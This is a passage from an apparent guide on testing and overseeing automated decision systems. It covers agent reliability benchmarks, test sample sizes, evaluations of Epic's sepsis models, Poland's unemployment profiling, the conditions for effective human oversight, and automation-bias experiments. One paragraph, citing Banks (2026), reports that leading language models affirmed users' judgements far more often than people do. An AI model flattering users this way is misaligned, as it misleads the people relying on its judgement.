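Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Most models performed well when tools broke or formats changed, but several did much worse when someone merely reworded the instructions,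 especially on GAIA.

Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, gave confidence levels clearly closer to their real success rates, and the most recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Someone using such a model for open-ended work can trust its estimate of how often it succeeds, but will get little warning of which tasks will fail.

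The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have released more capable models since, so these scores do not describe the best systems now available. A deployer can repeat the tests on a newer model, and would need to test it anyway because neither benchmark contains the deployer's own tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate work even as models become more capable, because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfect model would be reliable, since it would succeed on every run and could truthfully state complete confidence. But the models they tested were far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they argue that perfection will stay out of reach because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

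The reply is only partly convincing, because a benefits office does much the same work every year, and a model could come close to perfect at it even if researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Arithmetic also supports the objection on consistency, since a system with average accuracy *a* cannot have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, so measuring consistency is very informative, but it rises to 0.92 at 98% accuracy, which leaves little to learn. However, the 2% of decisions that are wrong may be trivial or ruinous, and may be spread over everybody or fall on one group. Accuracy may also drop when the office changes its form. High accuracy on last year's claims does not rule out these problems, so robustness and the severity of errors still need separate tests.

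### How many cases a test needs

The usual engineering definition of reliability is hard to apply to an agent that browses the web, because nobody can list the tasks it might face. It is easier to apply to a system used in a benefits office, because the law defines a correct decision and last year's claims are a reasonable sample of next year's. The office can therefore use ordinary statistics to work out how much it can conclude from a test.

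Suppose the system makes no serious errors in 3,000 test cases. If its true rate of serious errors were one in 1,000, it would pass 3,000 cases without one only about 5% of the time, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. The test therefore supports a rate below about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of cases without a serious error gives this limit approximately. A test of 100 such cases supports only a rate below about 3%, and supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000. If one serious error turns up, supporting the limit of one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases in total, with no second serious error. A system within that limit might still make up to ten serious errors a month in an office that decides 10,000 claims a month.

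For more common errors, the office can estimate the rate directly. If it finds 30 errors in 1,500 cases, the estimated rate is 2%. Wilson's method, a standard one, gives a 95% range for the true rate of about 1.4% to 2.8%. That is precise enough for many purposes, although a rate at the top of the range would mean 280 wrong decisions a month instead of the expected 200.

The ranges are much wider for smaller groups. Suppose 150 of the test cases came from people who applied on paper, and the system got six of them wrong. The error rate is 4%, with a range of about 1.8% to 8.5%. The true rate for paper applicants may be no higher than everyone else's, or it may be four times the average. A provider could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference between the groups, but the test is too small to show that the system treats them equally. To estimate a 4% rate to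 within about one percentage point either way, the office needs roughly 1,500 paper applications.

A severe fault is easier to detect. A random sample of 1,500 from a month's 10,000 claims would include about 75 of the 500 eligible claimants who have two part-time jobs. If the system wrongly refuses a fifth of them, the office should find around 15 wrongful refusals, and even the low end of the range for the true rate, about 13%, would be intolerable. A small sample can therefore reveal gross unfairness but cannot rule out moderate unfairness. An office that wants to protect a particular group should test more of its members than a random sample would include, then adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate.

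All these calculations are valid only if the test cases resemble the real ones and the errors are independent of one another. Testing the system on 3,000 reworded versions of 100 claims gives the office evidence about only 100 claims. The office also needs to know the right answers. It could ask two experienced caseworkers to decide each test claim separately, without seeing the system's output, and have a third settle their disagreements. This is expensive, but without it some of the errors counted against the system will be mistakes by the people who marked it.

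### The Epic sepsis model

A large test doesn't help much if its cases come from somewhere unlike the place where the system will be used. Offices and hospitals differ in the people they serve, how their staff record information and sometimes what they count as a right answer. Hospitals across the United States had this problem with a model meant to warn them of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days.

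Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

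Epic stated that the model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. According to Epic's published figures, reported in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), 16% of the patients flagged at a threshold of 4% had sepsis, rising to 50% at a threshold of 40%.

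In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 past stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

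In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged around 180 patients, of whom about 22 had it, and missed the other 44. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each. The main figure, an AUROC of 0.63, describes how well the model ranks patients, not how often its alerts are right. Some press reports misread it, including Tech Brew (2021), which wrote that the model was correct 63% of the time.

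In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons why Epic's accuracy figures were higher than the Michigan team's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, when an alert is of little use to them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and did not credit the model with alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but thought that only the Michigan team's measure mattered to patients.

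Epic disputed the study. Tech Brew reported that the company said the researchers had left out the validation and tuning a hospital should do before deployment. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that Epic also objected to the alert threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than two-thirds of the cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's point about validation is better, but in making it the company in effect conceded that a hospital could not rely on its published figures.

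In 2023 researchers tested the same model at nine hospitals in one network and found AUROCs from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These are the hospitals that most need a good warning. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the independent studies of the original model, which cover 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The margin of error, 0.61 to 0.70, is entirely below the range Epic had reported.

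Another Michigan team tested the model using only data from before a patient had received any test or treatment for sepsis. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model was then no more accurate than a coin toss. Much of its apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered.

Some evidence favours the original model. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department to test whether showing doctors and pharmacists the model's warnings led to earlier antibiotics. Epic's director of nursing told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the approach worked well enough for MetroHealth to end the trial early and use the alerts for all emergency patients. The director credited people and process as well as the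 software. A model that ranks patients poorly may still help if a trained team checks its alerts, but the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the model.

Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the new model uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Each hospital can also train it on data from its own past patients.

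Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to what Epic had found in its own tests, and the new model performed better than the old one at every site. It still performed well when the researchers counted only warnings given before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

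The differences between sites remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more patients. False alarms also remained common, as between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. At Michigan, the researchers also had to leave out 30% of the sepsis cases, because the model gives no dependable score in the first hour until a blood count is available.

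Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new model in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study. A hospital that uses either version has the records it needs to repeat that study on its own patients, so it could not easily argue that checking the model was too expensive.

### Refusing, limiting or piloting a system

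With its own test results and the limits it wrote down beforehand, a deployer has better options than simply buying the system or not.

The city should refuse a system that exceeds the limits if nobody can fix it at a reasonable cost. It should also refuse a system it cannot test, for instance because the right answer depends on facts that are never recorded in the file.

Limiting the system makes sense when the test shows where it fails. Suppose all 100 of the month's wrongful refusals fall on the 500 eligible claimants with two part-time jobs. The city can send every claim of that kind to a caseworker and let the system decide the rest. At 20 minutes a file and €30 an hour, the 500 claims cost €5,000 a month, plus a little for ineligible claimants who also have two jobs. At their usual 5% error rate, caseworkers will wrongly refuse 25 of the 500 instead of 100, so each wrongful refusal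 prevented costs about €67 in staff time. If caseworkers instead decided all 2,000 refused claims afresh, with the same error rate, they would prevent about 95 wrongful refusals for €20,000, or about €210 each. The saving is possible only because the failures are predictable and the city tested enough of these claims to find the pattern.

If the test results are good, the next step is a pilot, which can begin without any risk to claimants. In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the system runs on live cases, but the staff who decide them never see its outputs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent trial of Epic's second model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston. They trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. Between March and August 2024, it scored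 almost 200,000 new encounters, updating each score every 15 minutes, and no clinician saw the scores. The researchers calculated the minimum number of patients in advance and did not change the model during the trial.

Even a trial of that size included few sepsis cases from some groups. The smallest racial category had only 36 patients with sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the estimated precision for that group, averaged over all alert thresholds, ranged from 0.09 to 0.32. For white patients, with 4,520 cases, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.25.

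El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) that reviews of clinical AI increasingly treat silent trials, local validation and subgroup checks as steps to take before activation. Practice lags behind. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), the same team looked for studies of how medical AI performs after development and found only 18 that qualified, few of which followed a system in live use.

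A silent trial can't show what people will do with the outputs, since nobody sees them. The benefits office would learn the system's error rate but not whether caseworkers correct its mistakes or copy them. To find out, the office has to let the system influence real decisions on a small scale, perhaps in one district, with the old process ready to take over. The office should decide beforehand what result would end the pilot, because staff who have spent six months making a system work will be reluctant to stop it.

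The more a system will do alone, the better its test results must be. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores that an agent must reach before it leaves a pilot, and raising them as its autonomy grows. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if its output were final. The lower standard is justified only if the person checking catches the failures, so the deployer has to test that too.

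### Signs of a weak test

A system can score well on a test because most of the cases were easy. In the trial at Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart. A benefits system would also do well on a test full of routine renewals, so the city should ask for separate results on new and complicated claims.

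A model's test results also depend on whether it is scored by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored Epic's second model both ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. Nurses receive predictions one at a time and can't know which will be the patient's highest, so the lower figure is closer to their experience. A hospital deciding which patients to put on a watch list might reasonably use the higher one.

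A system's score also depends on who decided what counted as correct. Dutta and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same model under three official definitions of sepsis, so a provider free to choose the definition afterwards could pick the one that gave the highest score. In the benefits office, the easiest answers to test against are the decisions caseworkers made last year, but a system that had learned to repeat their mistakes would score very well on that test. Old files may also contain notes that caseworkers added while deciding, which give the system clues it won't have for new claims.

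Other warning signs are easier to spot. A report that gives only an overall percentage, without the number of cases, a range or results for separate groups, leaves out most of what the city needs to know. The city should be equally suspicious if the provider adjusted the system after seeing the test cases, since the score then partly reflects how well the system was adjusted to those cases. Results apply only to the version tested, so the city's contract should name that version and require the provider to announce any change early enough for the city to repeat the test.

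## Designing the work of human oversight

A system that passes its tests will still make mistakes, and the one in the benefits office makes about 200 a month. To deal with them, the city has to appoint caseworkers as overseers and also decide what they read, how much time they have and what they may change. If it gets these decisions wrong, even very good caseworkers will prevent little harm.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

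In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To prevent a harm reliably, people need causal power (some action would prevent the harm), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they are able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out). Sterz and colleagues therefore argue that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

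Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a tool that ranks university applicants may need only a committee that is free to disregard the ranking. Overseers lack causal power when they have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In the benefits office, a caseworker might change a refusal to an approval after the software has already closed the claim. The city's records would then contain overrides that made no difference to what claimants received.

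Epistemic access means knowing enough, if not everything, to recognise a risk and choose the right response. A caseworker who sees only the word "refused", without the income figures behind it, can't tell a correct refusal from a wrong one. If caseworkers override correct decisions about as often as wrong ones, that is a sign they lack this access.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and follow through. Overseers can lose it through lack of sleep, or because the job is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The EDPS reports that US accident investigators also criticised Uber's system for doing too little to detect or prevent such distraction. Signs of lost self-control also appear in office work, where caseworkers spend less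 time on each file and find fewer errors towards the end of a shift.

Overseers have fitting intentions when they want to reduce risks and give proper weight to everyone's interests. A racist overseeing a university admissions system could mark down highly ranked applicants of colour. Employers can also create bad intentions. According to the EDPS, many employees under Robodebt processed debt notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded quantity over accuracy. If nearly all overrides favour the employer, there is reason to suspect a problem of this kind.

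All four conditions are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, because a caseworker and the overseer of a factory robot have very different needs.

### When an effective overseer misses an error

On a common philosophical account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Fitting intentions are necessary because the racist in the admissions office is fully responsible for what happens but protects nobody.

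A caseworker can have the whole file, enough time, the power to overrule the system and the desire to get the decision right, and still miss an error. Suppose the system refuses a claim because it has counted a €900 loan from the claimant's sister as income. The bank statement shows only a transfer from someone with a different surname. After thinking about it, the caseworker takes the money for wages and lets the refusal stand.

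If epistemic access means knowing about this particular error, the caseworker lacked it and so was not effective. On this reading, nobody who met all four conditions could ever miss an error, because they would know about it, be able to correct it and want to. The city could tell whether an overseer was effective only after learning whether they had succeeded, which would not help it design the job. This reading also excuses too much, because a caseworker who never opened the file would lack the knowledge too, and would escape responsibility unless people can be responsible for their own ignorance.

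Epistemic access is better defined as having enough information to find most errors of the kind the overseer is looking for. An effective overseer can then still miss an error. Responsibility must also be defined so that an overseer can be responsible for a decision without being to blame for it. The caseworker has to answer for the refusal, and has a good answer because they read the file carefully and drew a reasonable conclusion.

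On this reading, meeting the four conditions does not guarantee good results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, and a team that met all four conditions could still catch few errors if the errors were hard to see. The conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight fails. If one is missing, the city cannot expect the overseer to prevent harm, and it has little right to blame them afterwards. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating that person.

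### Choosing the layer and the cases

The city first has to divide its effort among the three layers of oversight. Only real-time checks happen early enough to prevent a wrongful refusal, but they take the most staff time. Systemic checks take much less time per claim, and compliance checks help only where a law or contract already covers the problem.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues against human oversight of systems that advise people on decisions. People mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they reject the system's advice when following it would help most. Decision makers who know this should commit in advance to defer to the system. As with the objection from superior accuracy, someone still has to check that the system does better than people, here on difficult cases. The argument supports stopping caseworkers from choosing by instinct which outputs to question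 more strongly than it supports removing them altogether.

The city therefore needs a rule for which claims a person reviews. Reviewing every claim leaves nobody out, but it is expensive and very dull for the reviewers. Reviewing a random sample is cheaper and gives a fair estimate of the error rate. The EDPS warns that reviewers usually look at a sample after the decisions have taken effect, and that sampling does not protect people outside the sample.

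A third option is to select the claims that the system is most likely to have decided wrongly. In the test of 1,500 past claims, the fifth with the lowest confidence contained 60% of the mistakes. If live claims are similar, the 2,000 low-confidence claims in a month contain 120 of the 200 mistakes, whereas 2,000 claims chosen at random would contain only 40. The other 80 mistakes are among the 8,000 claims that the system was confident about, and no caseworker would see them if people reviewed only low-confidence claims. The city should therefore add a random sample of the confident decisions. A monthly sample of 500 would contain about five mistakes, so it would protect few claimants, but over several months an analyst could see what the mistakes have in common.

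Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal method called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that has at least a preset probability, say 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system issues the decision automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. Restricting people to the set has made final decisions more accurate on some tasks. But in up to 5% of cases the set omits the right answer, and a caseworker bound by this rule could not choose it even after spotting the mistake. A benefits office should let caseworkers choose an answer outside the set if they give a reason.

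### What overseers see, and when

The evidence on whether explanations help overseers is mixed, and much of it comes from older systems. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written case descriptions. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate. Other 2021 research also found that explanations can increase over-reliance. But in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance. They also found that people value explanations most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and they have something to gain from being right.

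The difference may arise because some explanations make an output easier to check, while others only make it sound sensible. "Refused because of irregular income" gives a caseworker nothing to look up, whereas "Refused because €900 received on 3 March counts as wages" points to a line in a bank statement that the caseworker can ask the claimant about. Today's models write much more fluent explanations than those of 2021, but fluency doesn't make an explanation easier to check. Sterz and colleagues also stress that overseers need to understand the data that went into a system as well as its output.

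Confidence scores can direct attention to doubtful cases, but Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits for people overseeing a system. A caseworker who sees "99% confident" has a reason to skim, and will be least careful when the system is confident and wrong. The city could use the scores to choose which files to send to a caseworker, then hide the scores from that caseworker.

When overseers see the system's output matters because people tend to notice whatever fits the first answer they see. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant, for example, pays more attention to facts that agree with it. Asking overseers to form their own view first seems to reduce this effect, although people like systems that require this less. It also removes most of the time saving, since the caseworker has to decide the claim from scratch. It is therefore best suited to a small number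 of claims where an error would do serious harm.

### Time and the power to overrule

Managers often plan the time for oversight last, although it limits everything else. If caseworkers spent six minutes reviewing each of a city's 10,000 monthly claims, the work would take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff at 140 hours each. Six minutes is enough to compare the main figures with the documents, but a full reading takes about 20. If the city paid for only two caseworkers, they would have 280 hours between them, which they could use in several ways.

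| How two caseworkers spend 280 hours | Claims read | Mistakes among them | Share they must catch to correct 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 seconds on every claim | 10,000 | 200 | 25% |
| Six minutes on each low-confidence claim and 800 others | 2,800 | 128 | 39% |
| 20 minutes on some of the low-confidence claims | 840 | About 50 | Nearly all |

Reviewing every claim looks best if we count only the mistakes caseworkers could catch. But they would also have to hurry through 9,800 correct decisions, and if they wrongly overrode just 1% of those, they would add 98 mistakes while removing 50. At six minutes a claim, the same rate of wrongful overrides would add only 27. The 20-minute plan makes sense if the city picks claims where a mistake could make someone lose their home. Finding out how many mistakes caseworkers catch at each speed would take an experiment.

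Overseers also have to be able to use their authority without suffering for it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a duty to explain decisions may make overseers more attentive, but that having to file a report after every override may lead them to leave wrong outputs uncorrected. It is still reasonable for overrides to take some effort, because wrongful ones harm people too. The city could ask for a one-line reason in every reviewed case, whether the caseworker changes the decision or accepts it, so that accepting is no easier than overriding. For the most serious claims, it could have a second caseworker decide without knowing the first one's answer. This doubles the staff time but doesn't favour the system's answer.

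The city needs separate rules for who can stop the whole system. If only a senior manager can do it, a fault that a caseworker finds on Friday afternoon may keep producing wrongful refusals all weekend. If any caseworker can do it, a false alarm delays about 500 claims for each working day the system is stopped. As a compromise, the city could let any caseworker suspend one kind of decision, such as refusals of claimants with two jobs, until a manager reviews it the next working day. This would briefly delay a few claims, which is usually much less harmful than a weekend of wrongful refusals.

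### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the scoring. A counsellor interviewed the person and filled in a questionnaire. Together with registration data, this answered 24 questions, each worth up to eight points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was less employable. Someone with more than 22 points went into the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of training and subsidies. Someone with more than 59 went into the third, which in practice excluded people from most programmes. Every woman automatically received one extra point, so a woman who gave the same answers as a man with 59 points got 60 and went into the third profile instead of the second.

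The third profile affected about 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. A few may have preferred it because it let them keep free health insurance without having to look for work. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people could not appeal against the result, which left the counsellor as their main protection.

Officially, the software only gave advice, and counsellors could reject it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they rejected its advice in just under one case in 100, and later research put the rate below 4%. Most of them lacked the time to consider each result, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. They had to justify their decision only if they departed from the software's advice. The EDPS adds that counsellors had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override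 a result. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

A low override rate does not prove that oversight failed. In the benefits office, caseworkers who caught half of the system's errors and made no wrongful overrides would change only 1% of its decisions. In Poland, there is other evidence that staff did not simply agree with the software. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Some counsellors also adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted. The override rate therefore understates their influence, but the ministry could not learn from these adjustments because they were not recorded.

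Counsellors in offices that banned overrides had no official causal power. Epistemic access was poor everywhere because the software presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Officials had also tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, so each person's result depended partly on a quota. Fear of supervisors gave even well-meaning staff a reason to accept results they doubted. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) concludes that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology all shaped how staff oversaw the system, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking.

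The country's audit office found that the system could discriminate. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled against it on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data it used. The government then abolished the system. Better training for counsellors would not have been enough, because many of them already doubted the results and had no safe way to act on their doubts.

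### Making oversight bearable

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with experience of marking student work to oversee an AI system that graded tests. The participants were psychologists and computer scientists, divided into four groups. They had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves but soon found this impossible. In discussions afterwards, they described feeling frustrated, bored, tired or useless.

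The work was more satisfying when participants chose a narrower aim. One participant, who thought that too many points did a student no harm, looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and had a better experience than the rest of the group. A benefits office that has set a stricter limit for wrongful refusals than for wrongful payments should tell its overseers so, rather than let each of them decide which errors matter more based on their own sympathies.

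Participants wanted a clear role, an understanding of how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution and contact with other people. They then designed screens on paper to meet these needs. Some removed the "accept" button for individual tests because it tempted them to re-mark everything. Others grouped unusual answers, separated finding errors from fixing them, or added reminders to take breaks. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Two groups gave the AI a friendly character, in one case a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that such characters could make overseers trust the AI too much.

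Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with psychological research on job design into 12 points for designers. Some of the points conflict. For example, more freedom can make the job more meaningful but leave overseers unsure of their role. The study was small, its participants were aged 20 to 32, and it did not test whether the new screens helped anyone catch more errors. An office that must approve each refusal individually also could not remove the "accept" button. But the slide into re-marking is a useful warning, because experienced caseworkers also know how to do the system's job and may find it hard to avoid doing it themselves.

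Training can address the overseer's attitude. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried "moral exercises" with a company, a group of researchers and a class of students. Participants each wrote down the risks they saw in an AI application, chose the most important and read it aloud while the others listened without comment. The exercises might strengthen self-control and appropriate intentions, but the three pilots tested only whether they were practical, so the results do not show whether participants became better overseers.

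Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends more on relationships between people than on pairing one person with one machine. Caseworkers learn to recognise a strange claim partly by asking colleagues, and a system that always sounds certain gives them less reason to ask. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and worries that professionals who get used to this affirmation will tolerate less criticism from one another. Overseers also need to work with the developers, who can fix the cause of an error, and with the people the decisions affect.

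Banks does not test whether closer relationships lead overseers to catch more errors, but the theory fits the Polish case, where fear of supervisors made counsellors less willing to overrule the software. It would also take little time to try in the benefits office. If the two caseworkers and an analyst from the provider spent two hours a week discussing difficult claims, the caseworkers would lose about 16 of their 280 hours a month. At six minutes per claim, they would review about 160 fewer claims, which would be worthwhile if one of the meetings led the provider to fix a fault causing dozens of wrongful refusals a month.

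## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims in a month and gets 200 wrong. Caseworkers review every claim and catch half of these mistakes, but they also wrongly override 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 98 new mistakes. At six minutes a claim, the review takes 1,000 hours and reduces the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 198.

If the reviewers had caught 80% of the mistakes and wrongly overridden only 0.5% of the correct decisions, 89 decisions would have been wrong after review. A manager who only counted overrides could hardly tell these teams apart, because one changes 198 decisions a month and the other 209. To tell which kind of team it has, the office needs to measure both the share of mistakes caught and the share of correct decisions wrongly overridden.

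### The break-even point

Review reduces the number of errors only while *w*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override, stays below a break-even rate, *f*. Rearranging the earlier condition, *d* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*), gives this rate in terms of the system's error rate, *e*, and the detection rate, *d*:

*f* = *ed* / (1 − *e*)

| System's error rate | Break-even rate if reviewers catch 50% | Break-even rate if reviewers catch 80% |
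|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A review team that catches half of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions improves the results when the system errs in 10% of cases. If the provider cuts the error rate to 2% and the team performs as before, it makes the results worse because it introduces more errors than it corrects.

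In other words, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the opening example, 100 of the 198 overrides were right.

The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let *k* be the harm of the kind of mistake that reviewers correct, divided by the harm of the kind they introduce. The break-even rate becomes *k* × *ed* / (1 − *e*). Suppose the city judges a wrongful refusal to be ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, which is a moral judgement that no test can supply. Of the system's 2,000 refusals, 100 are wrong. Caseworkers who read only refusals and catch half of the wrong ones would break even if they wrongly overrode 26% of the correct refusals, compared with 2.6% if all mistakes counted equally. The 8,000 approvals include 100 wrongful payments. If caseworkers catch half of those, they break even when they turn just five of the 7,900 correct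 approvals into refusals. The same people could therefore do a lot of good by reading refusals but a lot of harm by reading approvals.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

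In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cautions against applying these figures to real screening. The experiment used no real AI system, no patient depended on the ratings, and systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens at work. Experience may also protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the software marked aneurysms that did not exist, inexperienced readers gave a clean result 23% of the time, down from 63% without the software. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without it.

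People also overlook what a system fails to mark. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. A caseworker who looks mainly at the figures the software highlights could miss an unmarked one in the same way.

Training does not reliably stop reviewers from missing errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers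 had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial did not test whether they would have done worse without it.

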